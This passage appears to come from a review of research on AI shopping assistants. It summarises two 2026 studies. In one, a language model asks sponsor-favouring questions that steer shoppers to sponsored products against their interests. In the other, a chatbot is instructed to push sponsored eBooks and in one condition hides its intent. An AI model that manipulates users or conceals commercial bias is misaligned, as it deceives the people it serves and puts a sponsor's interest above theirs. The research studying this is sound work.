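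An AI can also influence a choice through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. *Just Ask for a Table* tests a user who already knows what she wants, but many shoppers work this out during the conversation. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a language model chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 simulated shopping cases when the shopper was asked a neutral question, and in 28 when the question was designed to favour the sponsor. The question favouring the sponsor made the result worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none. All the choices stayed within the shopper's budget, so a user who checked only the price would not have noticed the difference.

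Unlike these two tests, the experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) has real people make purchases. Participants choose an eBook from a real catalogue with the help of a chatbot instructed to push sponsored titles. One group gets a warning and sees a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. In another group, the chatbot tries to hide its intent. Participants then decide whether to keep the book or take $1 instead, and decide again after learning that some of the books were sponsored.

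This design can test the claim that advice from a biased AI does no harm, on average, to someone who knows about the bias and can ignore it. If the claim holds for real shoppers, those who are warned should value their books at least as much as people who chose without the chatbot. If many people in the other groups give up their books once they learn about the sponsors, the chatbot's influence depended on their not knowing about the sponsorship.
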